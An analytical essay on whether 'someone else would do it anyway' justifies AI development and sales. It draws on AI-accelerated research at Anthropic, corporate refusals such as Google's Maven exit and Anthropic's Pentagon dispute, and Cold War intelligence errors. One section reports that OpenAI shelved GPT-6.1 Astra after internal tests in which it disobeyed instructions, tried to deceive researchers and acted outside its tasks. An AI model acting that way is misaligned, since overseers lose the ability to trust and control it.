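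People who think Radford changed the course of AI argue that he and a few colleagues pursued an approach that was unpopular until it succeeded. They say the field would have gone in a very different direction if just those few had given up research. Others think the idea was close to obvious once the transformer existed, so someone else would have had it within months without Radford.

The early record supports the second view on one point. Before the first GPT paper, other researchers had published two methods, ULMFiT and ELMo, that trained a language model on ordinary text and then used what it had learned for other tasks. Google published BERT, a pretrained transformer, four months after GPT. The BERT paper compares its model with GPT, so the two results weren't wholly independent. Still, with this many groups working on similar ideas, it seems likely that someone would have pretrained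 a transformer by about 2019 even without GPT.

BERT, however, learned to fill in missing words, whereas GPT learned to continue a text. OpenAI went on to build much larger models of the GPT kind, and ChatGPT came from them. Knowing that others would have pretrained a transformer doesn't tell us whether or when they would have scaled up that kind of model. Without Radford, the field might have produced as much research but of a different kind, as biomedical subfields do after a star scientist dies.

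Even if Radford only made the work happen sooner, the delay without him might have shrunk over time. Chips would have kept improving, so a team that started two years later could have trained larger models from the start and partly caught up.

### AI that does research

If AI can do researchers' work, the number of talented people may stop limiting how fast a company advances. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff saw confidential company data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main result is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, progress was 1.1 to 2.9 times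 as fast as before, and 1.4 times as fast when the analysis included other developers' models.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and computing power still does, better methods must contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate of progress from better methods.

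Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

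Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. If this is right, a developer with excellent AI researchers but few chips would speed up much less than Anthropic has.

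A tenfold gain in labour also doesn't necessarily make people easier to replace. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If a tenth of those researchers left, the company would lose a tenth of its research labour, just as it would without AI. Progress would slow by about 6%, by Tadepalli's formula. But if AI did nine-tenths of the work without human direction, losing a tenth of the people would cut total labour by only 1% and slow progress by about 0.5%. Whether AI weakens the talent limit therefore depends more on how much it can do without the researchers than on how much faster it makes them.

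So far, Anthropic seems closer to the first case. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude writes much of the code, and engineers direct and review it. This makes someone who mainly writes code easier to replace, but someone who is good at choosing what to try may be harder to replace than before, because each choice now directs far more work.

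This could change quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If Todd is right, most people who turn down a research job at Anthropic will soon make little difference to its pace. A company without access to comparable AI would still have to find someone else to take the job.

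## What happened when AI companies refused or held back

When an AI company refuses a customer or withholds a product, outsiders can see whether anyone takes its place. Too few such cases are public for statistical analysis, so it makes sense to treat them like medical case reports and ask the same questions of each. These are who stepped in, how soon, how good the substitute was, what the company lost by refusing, and what conditions of use the new supplier set.

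### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

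Other companies were willing to work on Maven. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a young defence company, was doing so, and Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, had taken over from Google. Google had given about nine months' notice, so the Pentagon may never have gone without a supplier.

Maven has since grown far beyond drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System now supplies intelligence analysis and helps with targeting, under contracts that could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and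 now takes one person four hours. Sankar has a commercial interest in this claim, but even a much smaller saving would mean that Maven can do far more than the project Google left.

Anyone who predicted in 2018 that Maven would continue without Google was therefore right. We know much less about how much Google's exit delayed the project. Google had worked on image recognition, while Palantir's platform combines many kinds of data, so Palantir was not an exact replacement. Maven might have reached its present size years earlier with Google's engineers, or the Pentagon might have turned to Palantir anyway.

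### Facial recognition and cloud storage

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their facial recognition business within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police departments and would not do so until the country had a national law on the subject.

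Police could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which had been selling to them all along. By its own count, Clearview had about 600 law enforcement agencies as users in early 2020 and about 3,100 the following year. This growth doesn't show that Clearview replaced the three companies that held back, because it was already growing fast before June 2020 and two of the three had few or no police customers. An agency that did switch from Rekognition to Clearview got a more intrusive tool, since police generally used Rekognition to search their own collections of booking photographs, while Clearview searches billions of pictures that it copied from the web.

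Amazon had said its pause might give Congress time to pass rules. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely. Some cities and states restricted police use of facial recognition in those years, but San Francisco had already banned it in 2019, so the companies' decisions were not the only cause.

Microsoft's refusal in 2025 came after the customer had begun to leave. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Seven weeks later Microsoft said it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Storage is easy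 to get from another supplier, much like rifles in the arms trade. It is less clear whether the unit could analyse the calls as well after the move, since that also depended on software. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, so the decision probably cost it little.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented refusal is Anthropic's. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI by July 2025. But Anthropic's Claude was the first model approved for classified networks, and Palantir had built it into Maven. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

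In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court record, says that Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term, and that it refused on the 26th. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's information chief gave staff 180 days to remove it.

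The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified work on 27 February, one day after the refusal, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). xAI had already signed one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. On 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight companies for its classified networks, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)).

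Replacing the software took much longer than signing contracts. In March, officials and contractors told Reuters that parts of Maven ran on workflows built with Claude, which Palantir would have to rebuild, and that some staff were doing by hand in Excel what Claude had done. One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean article, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The whole change took a little over seven months, less than the contractor's estimate, and finished about a month late. Some of that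 time was lost because staff who expected a settlement stalled, not because of the rivals' abilities.

We can't tell from these seven months how long the Pentagon would have managed without Claude, because it kept Claude while it prepared the substitutes, and used it in the war with Iran. If Anthropic had been able to switch everything off on 27 February, the military would have had a real gap. The quick signature is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Michael said the department had invited all four developers to supply models before the dispute, and OpenAI's account refers to earlier discussions. Michael thinks relying on one model is a mistake in any case, so even without the dispute the Pentagon would probably have brought in some of the others, perhaps more slowly.

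Opinions of the substitutes depend on who gives them and when. In March, a contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In October, Sankar said the change had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael and Sankar were both defending a change they had helped carry out. All three could be right, since the rivals released better models in the meantime. Anthropic did too, so a fair test would compare the substitutes with the Claude models the Pentagon could have had in September, and nobody has published one.

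Another official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This is poor evidence about the models, because the official blamed the government's unclassified AI portal, where users can't build agents or connect the AI to their email.

### Whether the new suppliers accepted what Anthropic refused

Anthropic was willing to keep selling to the Pentagon but refused to allow two uses. The stricter version of the claim that "someone else will do it anyway" is therefore that another company would allow those two uses.

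OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had, and lists three "red lines", which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Its models run only in the cloud, under safety software that OpenAI controls, with its own security-cleared staff involved. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than a ban, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* points out. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out, and that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even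 if they change.

Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon made the surveillance terms of their agreement stricter. On 2 March they added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, and the Pentagon confirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Anthropic's refusal had just made surveillance a national controversy, so it may well have improved the terms on which OpenAI replaced it. A State Department official said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed mainly about whether that wording would restrict the Pentagon in practice.

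Outsiders know less about the other suppliers. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contracts' guardrails. Someone else did supply the Pentagon with AI, but there is no public evidence on whether anyone has supplied it for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

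A company that refuses can later be the "someone else" in another company's dispute. Google left Maven in 2018, dropped the ban on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025, and is now one of the companies the Pentagon uses instead of Anthropic.

### The cost and the courts

The supply-chain label that the government imposed as punishment could cost Anthropic much more than the loss of its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Because the label also affected other companies that work for the military, Anthropic could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to evidence it gave the court that is described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

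The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and courts have reached opposite results on them. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government said it would appeal (The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the Pentagon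 could still exclude Claude.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch and expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

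Rivals kept releasing models. On 28 October Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis put first on its index. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had come out that month. So customers probably had a model about as capable as the shelved one within one or two months, although OpenAI never published the scores needed to confirm this.

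Google almost certainly did not release these models because OpenAI had held one back. Training takes so long that Google must have been well into developing them by September. It would have released Gemini 4 Carbon whether or not GPT-6.1 Astra was on sale, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have added another risky model to the market without keeping any other off it. The rivals' models also did not replace the particular danger of GPT-6.1 Astra, unless they were just as prone to deceive their users. The closest replacement was OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Astra.

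Holding back also seems to have done OpenAI little harm. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and by late November it was second on the index. But this was one short delay by a company with another model nearly ready, so we can learn little from it about how much a year's pause would hurt.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who stepped in | How soon | Quality of the substitute | Cost to the company | Conditions of use |
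|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Anduril, Palantir | By about the end of the contract | Different at first, far more capable later | The contract and any later military work | Targeting allowed |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, facial recognition, 2020 | Specialists already in the market | At once | Clearview's searches more widely | Probably small | Set by the new supplier and local law |
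| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Reportedly Amazon | Days to move the data | Unknown | Probably small | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Pentagon, 2026 | OpenAI, xAI, Google and others | One day to sign, seven months to finish | Disputed | Up to $200 million, and perhaps billions through the label | "All lawful" uses, with some limits |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI itself | One to two months | Probably similar | Probably small | Each developer's own |

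Somebody else was available in every row, but this is only limited support for the replacement claim because the table covers only refusals that became public. Companies seldom announce that they have turned a customer away. Suppose 20 companies each refuse a different customer and only three do so publicly. If those three customers find another supplier and most of the other 17 give up, the public record will still show replacement every time. Companies may also refuse more readily when little money is at stake, as IBM and Microsoft did over facial recognition, and a supplier with a small market share is easy to replace.

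The customers could also wait. Google allowed months for the handover, as did the Pentagon's phase-out order, and OpenAI's users still had its previous model. These cases are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a company withdraws suddenly, or when the customer's need will pass within six months. After the suspensions of arms deliveries, Egypt and Indonesia took years to sign with a new supplier, which suggests that a gap can be long when no substitute is ready.

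Most of these companies also acted alone, and rivals that had made no similar commitment were free to take the work. The facial recognition limits came closest to a joint refusal, but there was no agreement with the specialist suppliers. These cases therefore can't show what would happen if all the leading developers refused the same use.

A refusal can also have effects that outlast the contract. Google's principles kept it out of weapons work, at least officially, for more than six years. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which could make their employers more careful about similar terms. But a refusal can also weaken later ones. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, a single company has less leverage over it than Anthropic had in February. And if the appeals court's ruling survives, the next developer that considers refusing will know that the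 government can exclude it from military supply chains. Fewer companies will then refuse, and "someone else will do it" will be more likely to be true.

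## What was later learned about feared rival programmes

Governments often defend their own weapons programmes by pointing to a rival's. The rival usually keeps its work secret, so nobody can check the claim when the decision is being made. Captured papers, declassified estimates and defectors have since made it possible to check some famous examples. In two of the three cases here, the German atomic bomb and the Soviet "missile gap", the rival was doing far less than people feared. In the third, Soviet biological weapons, it was doing more. These cases can't show how often such fears are wrong, because they were hand-picked and historians write most about dramatic mistakes and deceptions.

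### The German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, American leaders believed that Germany was building an atomic bomb and was well ahead of the United States, according to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation. They had good reasons to worry. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and Germany began uranium research two years before the United States. When the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need, Germany quickly rebuilt it.

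This evidence showed that Germany could try to build a bomb, but not that it had decided to. Preston (2017) describes Allied intelligence as fragments from many sources, and argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case led the Allies to assume wrongly that the German government was trying to build one. By the end of 1942, the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum.

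The Allies learned this through the Alsos mission, which followed the advancing armies through Europe to capture German scientists, uranium and documents (Nuclear Museum, *Alsos Mission*, 2014). In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. This was about two years after the German decision. A British spy, Paul Rosbaud, may have reported that decision in 1942, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, a conference abstract, calls the published evidence thin.

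Starting the American project without proof was reasonable, because even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb might have justified the cost. But a project justified as insurance becomes harder to defend as the danger shrinks. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit, who pointed out that the Strasbourg papers were found eight months before the first American test. The United States finished the bomb anyway and used it against Japan. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the project began, but it doesn't explain why work continued after November 1944.

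After overestimating Germany's atomic programme, American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union's. Houghton reports a consensus that the Soviets would not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but they tested one in 1949. So the German case is no reason to assume that fears about rivals are always exaggerated.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy said during his 1960 presidential campaign that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the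 early 1960s.

U.S. intelligence agencies lowered their forecast of Soviet ICBM numbers in February 1960 and cut it drastically in September 1961. Both forecasts are National Intelligence Estimates (the agencies' joint judgements) and appear in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The table shows how many ICBMs the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have ready on launchers, alongside the Air Force's dissenting figures.

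| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Air Force dissent | Estimate of September 1961 | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | About 100 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | About 250 |

The Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, and the United States never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Even the figure of 10–25 was somewhat too high, so the February 1960 forecast for 1961 was more than five times the true number. The correction took nearly four years. By then analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders decided in 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

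The agencies had been fairly accurate about things they could observe, such as the missile's range and design, because they monitored its test flights. They knew much less about how many missiles the Soviets were building. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent of the CIA called the evidence on this "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out.

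Analysts filled the gap by reasoning about what Soviet leaders would want. They calculated, for example, that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would make the Soviets very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases. They saw no sign of a crash programme on that scale, so they forecast a smaller but still substantial force. The Air Force thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast more. Both forecasts depended heavily on opinions about Soviet aims.

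The analysts also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that there was no deployment. That is correct, but failing to find something is still evidence. At eight launchers per complex, a size the analysts later assumed for complexes under construction, a force of 140 missiles would have needed 18 launch complexes. If a search covered only a tenth of the possible locations and the complexes were scattered at random, the chance of missing all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%. The chance of missing both complexes of a two-complex force would be 81%. Finding nothing should therefore have made a large force look less likely than a small one. In the analysts' defence, they had never seen a deployed site, so they couldn't be sure they would recognise one.

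In April 1960 a small group of analysts from several U.S. agencies reported that the Soviet test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records that the agencies also made an "extensive re-examination" of their evidence that year. But their forecast for mid-1961 had barely changed by the presidential election. New information finally changed it, presumably including photographs from the first American spy satellites, though censors have removed the sources from the published text. Analysts positively identified launch complexes for the first time and found that many suspected sites were empty.

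The Air Force, which would benefit from a bigger missile budget, generally gave high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army often gave low ones. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, says that the Air Force and the Democrats both gained from the high estimates, but accepts that their motives are hard to establish. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also wanted Americans to believe the high estimates. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

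### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. Anyone who objected that the Soviet Union would carry on regardless would have been right. Between 1969 and 1971, its leaders decided to greatly expand their existing programme and use genetic engineering to make deadlier microbes, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. In April 1972 they signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the resulting programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

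American officials knew very little about Soviet work at the time. *U.S. Policy on CW–BW*, a National Security Council staff summary from October 1969, called the biological threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". The first defector from the Soviet programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992. Outsiders therefore waited roughly twenty years for the full correction.

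The American decision didn't depend on Soviet restraint. According to the staff summary, lethal biological weapons had no clear military use, partly because they were unreliable and a response in kind would come too late. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability. The claim that a rival would carry on was true, but it was a weak reason to keep the weapons, because matching the Soviet programme would have done little to protect Americans from it.

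Soviet officials also made a replacement claim, which was false. The KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. American intelligence may have made this more believable by spreading false stories of a secret American programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who think the deception "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

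In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could also claim that the weapons research had moved to universities and companies, and a tour of an old army site could not disprove that.

Other motives probably mattered too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised Soviet leaders, wanted money for modern biology and reportedly found that offering a weapon was the best way to get it. Zilinskas thinks military intelligence also exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win funding. The official documents are still secret, and the scientists who have talked were not senior enough to see the main decisions, so we can't say how much each motive contributed. But there is no good evidence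 that the Soviets expanded their programme because the Americans had ended theirs, and they might well have expanded it even if Nixon had kept the American one.

### Why some estimates were right

In all three cases, a rival's capacity was a poor guide to what it would build. Germany had the physicists and the Soviet Union had the missile industry, but neither built what the Americans feared. Almost any industrial country could make biological agents, as the National Security Council staff noted, so capacity was no sign that one country was about to build a vast programme. Estimates were better when someone had observed what was in dispute. The September 1961 estimate, for example, confirmed an earlier figure of about 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, because analysts had now identified many of the sites.

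Some activities are easier to observe than others. A missile complex is large and stays in one place, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. AI falls somewhere between the two. A government would struggle to hide the data centres that train leading models, because they are big and use a lot of electricity, but it could much more easily conceal what researchers inside them do with a finished model.

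The fact that someone benefits from an estimate is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is wrong. The Joint Chiefs had an institutional interest in keeping biological weapons, but a warning from them about the Soviet programme would still have been correct.

### Whether China is racing

The claim today is that China will build dangerous AI first if the United States slows down. It combines predictions about what China can do, what it wants and how it would react. China's ability is the easiest to check, since anyone can test its published models and analysts can estimate its chip production, which is a few per cent of Nvidia's.

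Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He contrasts China's focus on long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He has also called the idea of a race for decisive advantage a dangerous fiction, partly because it could become self-fulfilling. If each government speeds up because it expects the other to, both expectations will come true.

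*The Myth of the AI Race (2026)*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, makes the narrower objection that there is no single finish line, because America and China are following different paths and competing in many areas, including computing infrastructure and advanced models. Alvin Wang Graylin goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, and flatly rejects the idea that China would keep going if America slowed.

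People who profit from AI have promoted the opposite view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have spread it through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance". Andreessen has an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but as with the Joint Chiefs, this doesn't settle whether he is right.

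There is a serious case for his fear. Official plans don't fully describe what Chinese companies intend, and some say openly that they want to build AGI. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's main objective. A country could also produce dangerous AI without aiming for AGI, because a model good enough to write factory software may also be good at breaking into computers. Chinese models already do some of this work, only months behind American ones.

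Aims can also change. China's present priorities are those of a country that is behind and short of chips. If an American slowdown gave China a real chance to lead, its leaders might take it, much as Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme within about two years of Nixon's announcement. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is a good reply to the claim that China is already in an all-out race to AGI, but it is much weaker evidence about what China would do after an American slowdown, because there hasn't been one.

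People who predict that China would press ahead have the same problem, and they tend to be vaguer than the missile analysts were. Everyone could see when the forecast of 140 to 200 missiles by mid-1961 failed, because it gave a number and a date, which "China won't slow down" does not.

### What the two governments wrote down in 2026

The US and Chinese governments both made written statements about AI after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. They set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange is due by or in November. Neither statement commits either country to slow down, limit the training of models or let inspectors in.

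The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI". This small difference shows why one side's account of an agreement needs checking against the other's.

At the summit, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Two days after the texts came out, China called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These statements are some evidence that China is willing to discuss limits, but they are easy to make, and a country that is behind has reason to want the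 leader to slow down.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails", and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That report relies on Bessent's account. By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

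A text that both governments have published is stronger evidence of an agreement than an official's interview, because each government can hold the other to the same words. But the Soviet Union broke a written ban on biological weapons for about twenty years, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect its laboratories. Unless a promise about military AI could be checked, neither country could treat it as good evidence of what the other was doing.

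## Whether the argument justifies the act, and how people use it

Suppose a company has good evidence that a rival would take its place. It still needs a moral argument to get from that prediction to the conclusion that it may go ahead. Spelled out, the usual argument runs like this:

1. If we hold back, someone else will do much the same thing.
2. So the harm will happen whatever we do.
3. So our act makes no difference.
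4. It isn't wrong to do something that makes no difference.

The evidence about chips, weapons and rival models is relevant to the prediction in the first line. The second line doesn't follow from that prediction alone, because if a rival would replace only half of what we supply, the other half of the harm depends on us. The third line can be true only of the harm, since our act does affect who gets the money, which is usually why we want to do it. The last line is a moral principle, so market data can't settle it.

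### Objections to the principle

The simplest objection is that the principle excuses too much. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who hid Enron's losses and spent six years in prison, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder on the grounds that another murderer was available. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Fastow and also discusses the German doctors who selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz. These doctors often said afterwards that the killing would have gone on without them. They may well have been right, but hardly anyone thinks that this made it permissible to take part.

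Someone who uses the argument can reply that it was never meant to cover murder, and that it excuses only acts that would be acceptable apart from their consequences, such as selling a computer chip. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves open whether building a very dangerous AI system is that kind of act. The excuse may apply if building one is like selling a product that some buyers will misuse, but it fails if building one is more like exposing people to a risk of death without asking them, even if a rival would have exposed them to the same risk.

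A related objection, complicity, is that a person can be responsible for taking part in a wrong even if the others didn't need the help. If a company pollutes a river, we expect it to pay for the clean-up even if it proves that a competitor would have polluted the river instead, because the competitor didn't do it. In most of the AI disputes, too, the "someone else" is hypothetical when the company decides to act, so the company will have caused the harm by itself.

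The argument has a stranger result when several people really do act at once. If a firing squad of ten carries out an unjust execution, and any one of the ten bullets would have killed the prisoner, each soldier can truthfully say that refusing to fire would have saved nobody. If that were enough to clear one soldier, it would clear all ten, and the prisoner would have died without anyone doing wrong. To avoid this conclusion, we have to judge each soldier partly by what the ten did together. The same goes for AI developers who release similar models in the same month and each point to the others.

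Another objection accepts that only consequences matter but denies that one person's choice makes no difference. Suppose an airline adds a flight whenever 180 more people want to travel. Most passengers who stay at home change nothing, because the flight leaves anyway, but one in 180 causes a flight to be cancelled. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so on average each passenger is responsible for 1/180 of a flight, or one seat's share. Passengers who assume their ticket makes no difference are usually right, but they underestimate its expected effect.

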